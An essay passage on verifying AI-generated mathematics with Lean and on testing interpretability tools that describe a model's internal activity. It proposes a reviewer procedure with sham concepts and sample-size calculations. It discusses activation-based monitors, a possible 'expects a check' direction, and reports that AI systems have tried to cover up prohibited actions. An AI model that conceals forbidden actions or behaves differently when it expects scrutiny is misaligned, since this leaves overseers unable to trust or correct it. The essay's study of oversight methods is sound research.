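Buzzard says on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The claimed result in one paper is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never said the code proved more. Still, a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and assumed this meant the main result would have endorsed a claim that nobody had checked.

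Someone with enough computing power also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a file of 13 million lines of code, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

### What a correct proof explains

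A proof can be verified as correct and still teach people almost nothing. OpenAI's model found a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that becomes infinite in finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that it is right because of the Lean proof, but they call the version in ordinary language "mostly incomprehensible". They say much the same about most of the October papers. They prefer OpenAI's earlier work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry because other mathematicians understood it and built on it.

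*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes mathematicians' descriptions of their first reading of the October results. Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In the five-level grading of difficulty, this looks like a new combination of familiar patterns, and Sauer could spot the trick quickly because he already knew it. That doesn't mean he had followed the rest of either proof.

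Others expected slower progress. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, thought it would take months to check and digest the proofs. Nicholas Williams wrote that the end goal must always be human understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that this understanding has a practical use, because mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them for new purposes, which a certificate of correctness wouldn't let them do. He adds that people might leave the understanding to AI too.

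Checking and understanding can also help each other. The mathematician Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own proofs, which a team led by Johan Commelin verified in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze described the program as an assistant for finding a way through a jungle. Mathematicians' work therefore includes deciding whether a proof proves what it should and reorganising correct proofs until people can use them.

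OpenAI has started to treat making sense of AI outputs as a separate job. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), OpenAI published a mathematical result at once but held back a physics result and left outside specialists to decide how to release it. Where no checker exists, experts have to judge correctness and meaning together.

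### A description of a language model's thoughts

Alignment researchers face this problem when they use tools that translate a language model's internal activity into words. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in that activity would affect later parts of the computation. It averages these effects over many positions in text and uses the result to make the translation.

Some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters, mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings, and then filters out spurious words. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But if researchers judge a reading partly by whether it makes sense to them, they could discard an alien concept along with the noise.

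Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools are becoming more important because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only the written reasoning may therefore miss more. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

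Suppose a team claims that one direction in a model's activity represents the model's expectation that someone will check its work. Lean can't verify this, because the claim is about whether an English description fits a pattern of numbers, but researchers can test what the description predicts. The direction should be active when the model has reason to expect a check, and increasing the activity should make the model behave as if it expected one.

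This kind of testing provides some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where experiments can measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. These changes should help researchers learn when their intuitions are wrong, though only for behaviour they can produce often enough to study.

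### A vetting procedure

The organisers should decide what would count as failure before anyone sees the results. A June 2026 test of AI systems on research mathematics took a similar precaution. Gilbert explains in *First Proof, Second Proof* that mathematicians were to assess the human solutions weeks before the AI systems tried the problems. Experts would then meet for two days and grade the AI systems' answers much as journal referees do. Assessing the human solutions first gives the graders a standard that the AI's answers can't influence.

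To test the claimed "expects a check" direction, reviewers would read its description and a few examples, then predict how active it is on passages they have not seen. Agreeing that the description sounds right is not enough, because people found convincing patterns even in random directions in BERT. The new passages should come from several sources. A reviewer who thought BERT's neuron 221 stood for song titles would have predicted its activity well on more Quora questions but badly on Wikipedia.

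Some passages should distinguish the concept from a familiar substitute. The obvious substitute here is "the text mentions tests". The direction should be inactive on a story about pupils sitting an exam, because the story mentions a test but nobody is checking the model. It should be active on a request for code that another program will run, even if the request never mentions a test. If the reverse happens, the team has misread the direction. These cases also teach reviewers where the concept stops applying, which the AlphaZero lesson did little to do.

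The organisers could add sham concepts based on random directions to measure how often reviewers approve meaningless ones. The same tool should write the descriptions for both sham and real concepts. The shams must look as polished as the real concepts, or reviewers will learn to spot them by their presentation. Reviewers should know that there are shams but not how many, because if they knew the number, they might approve a fixed share.

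A random direction may partly overlap with something the model really uses, so the organisers can also pair a real direction with the description of a different one. Reviewers who approve the mismatch have accepted a sensible idea that doesn't belong to that direction. An equivalent test in mathematics would use a valid Lean proof whose statement leaves out a case. In medicine, organisers could use old records with known outcomes, so that a false recommendation wouldn't put any patient at risk.

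The experiment should include a control group, which the AlphaZero study lacked for its grandmasters. This group should study random examples for as long as the other experts study chosen ones. Both groups would learn how the tool presents its readings and what the test looks like, so the difference between their scores would measure what the chosen examples added.

Like the members of a chess panel, reviewers should submit their verdicts separately before any discussion, because the first opinion they hear can influence them all. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with estimates of the average price of German cars. People who first consider whether the average is above or below $100,000 typically give estimates about $35,000 higher than people who start from $30,000. Both groups deny that the first number affected them. A senior colleague's verdict could influence a panel in the same way,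 especially if the colleague sounds confident.

A retest some weeks later should include new passages, to check whether reviewers still have the concept, and repeats of old ones, to check whether their judgements are stable. Stability is far from certain even for experienced professionals. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's own diagnoses. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time.

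### How many answers are enough?

Organisers should calculate the size of a test, because intuition about sample sizes is poor. Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that even authors of statistics textbooks chose badly when they guessed. For a comparison between a taught group and a control group, the standard approximation is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of answers needed from each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers the two groups are expected to get right. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the control group guesses and gets 50% right, and the organisers want to detect an improvement to 70% in the taught group, each group has to supply 91 answers.

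That would be the total if every answer were independent, but one person's answers tend to be good or bad together. If each reviewer gives m answers and the correlation between answers from the same reviewer is r, the organisers must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 answers per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs 264 answers and so 14 reviewers, or 28 in total. Asking each reviewer 60 questions would reduce the total only to 22.

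Reviewers can also serve as their own controls, as the grandmasters could have done, by studying chosen examples for some concepts and random examples for others. This design needs far fewer people because a reviewer's general ability affects both scores equally and so cancels out. About 82 answers for each type of example are enough, which five reviewers could supply by answering 17 questions per type. This assumes that the lessons help everyone about equally and that learning one concept doesn't help with the others. The design also shows only whether teaching works for the set of concepts as a whole, and a firm verdict on each concept would take many more answers.

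### Cost, scarce experts and concepts nobody can learn

The procedure takes more work than generating the ideas it tests. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results used between $100 and $1,000 of computing, while Wilton expected the reading to take months. Nobody could put every machine concept through six kinds of test. The full procedure makes most sense when people will rely on the concept itself, for example by teaching it to doctors or using it to monitor a model. A mathematician who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can read the Lean statement and run the checker.

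When a tool produces many similar claims, organisers can test the tool by checking a random sample. If it writes 300 descriptions and 24 of a random sample of 30 pass, its success rate is probably between about 61% and 92%. That may be enough to decide whether the tool is useful, but it doesn't show that any single description is correct. The most important descriptions, such as those of rare and dangerous behaviour, may be worse than average and need separate tests.

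The shortage of experts matters less for some steps than for others. Predicting whether a passage will activate the concept labeled "expects a check" takes careful reading but no expertise in AI research, so ordinary readers could do much of this work while specialists design the cases where the familiar explanation should fail. This division wouldn't work for a machine concept in algebra or radiology, where only a specialist can make the predictions.

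The most serious objection is that the procedure could reject a sound concept because it is too complex to learn. A tablebase result is correct, but it has no compact cue that a player could learn. Reviewers should record "nobody learned this" separately from "this is wrong". People can still use such a concept if its results pass a good enough test. For example, they could use a monitor that detects nearly all the misbehaviour researchers deliberately plant, even if nobody can say what the monitor responds to.

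Good results on planted cases don't guarantee good results elsewhere. Lindsey mentions that AI systems have already tried to cover up prohibited actions, and a concealed case may differ from the planted ones. Without an explanation, it is harder to predict where the monitor will fail.

Other AI systems could do some of the reviewing. A second model could read a description too long for any person and predict the activity on thousands of passages in less time than a panel meeting takes. But it might share the first model's training data and mistakes, so it should be tested on the same shams and unseen cases as the human reviewers.

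Lean avoids much of this problem because an AI system writes the proof and a different, much simpler program checks it. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) explains that the guarantee that a proof is correct depends only on a tiny trusted core. The core can still contain errors, as a recent bug in Lean showed, but people can inspect and repair it. An AI reviewer that approves a description of another model's thoughts has no such core, so people can trust its approval only as far as its record on cases with known answers justifies.
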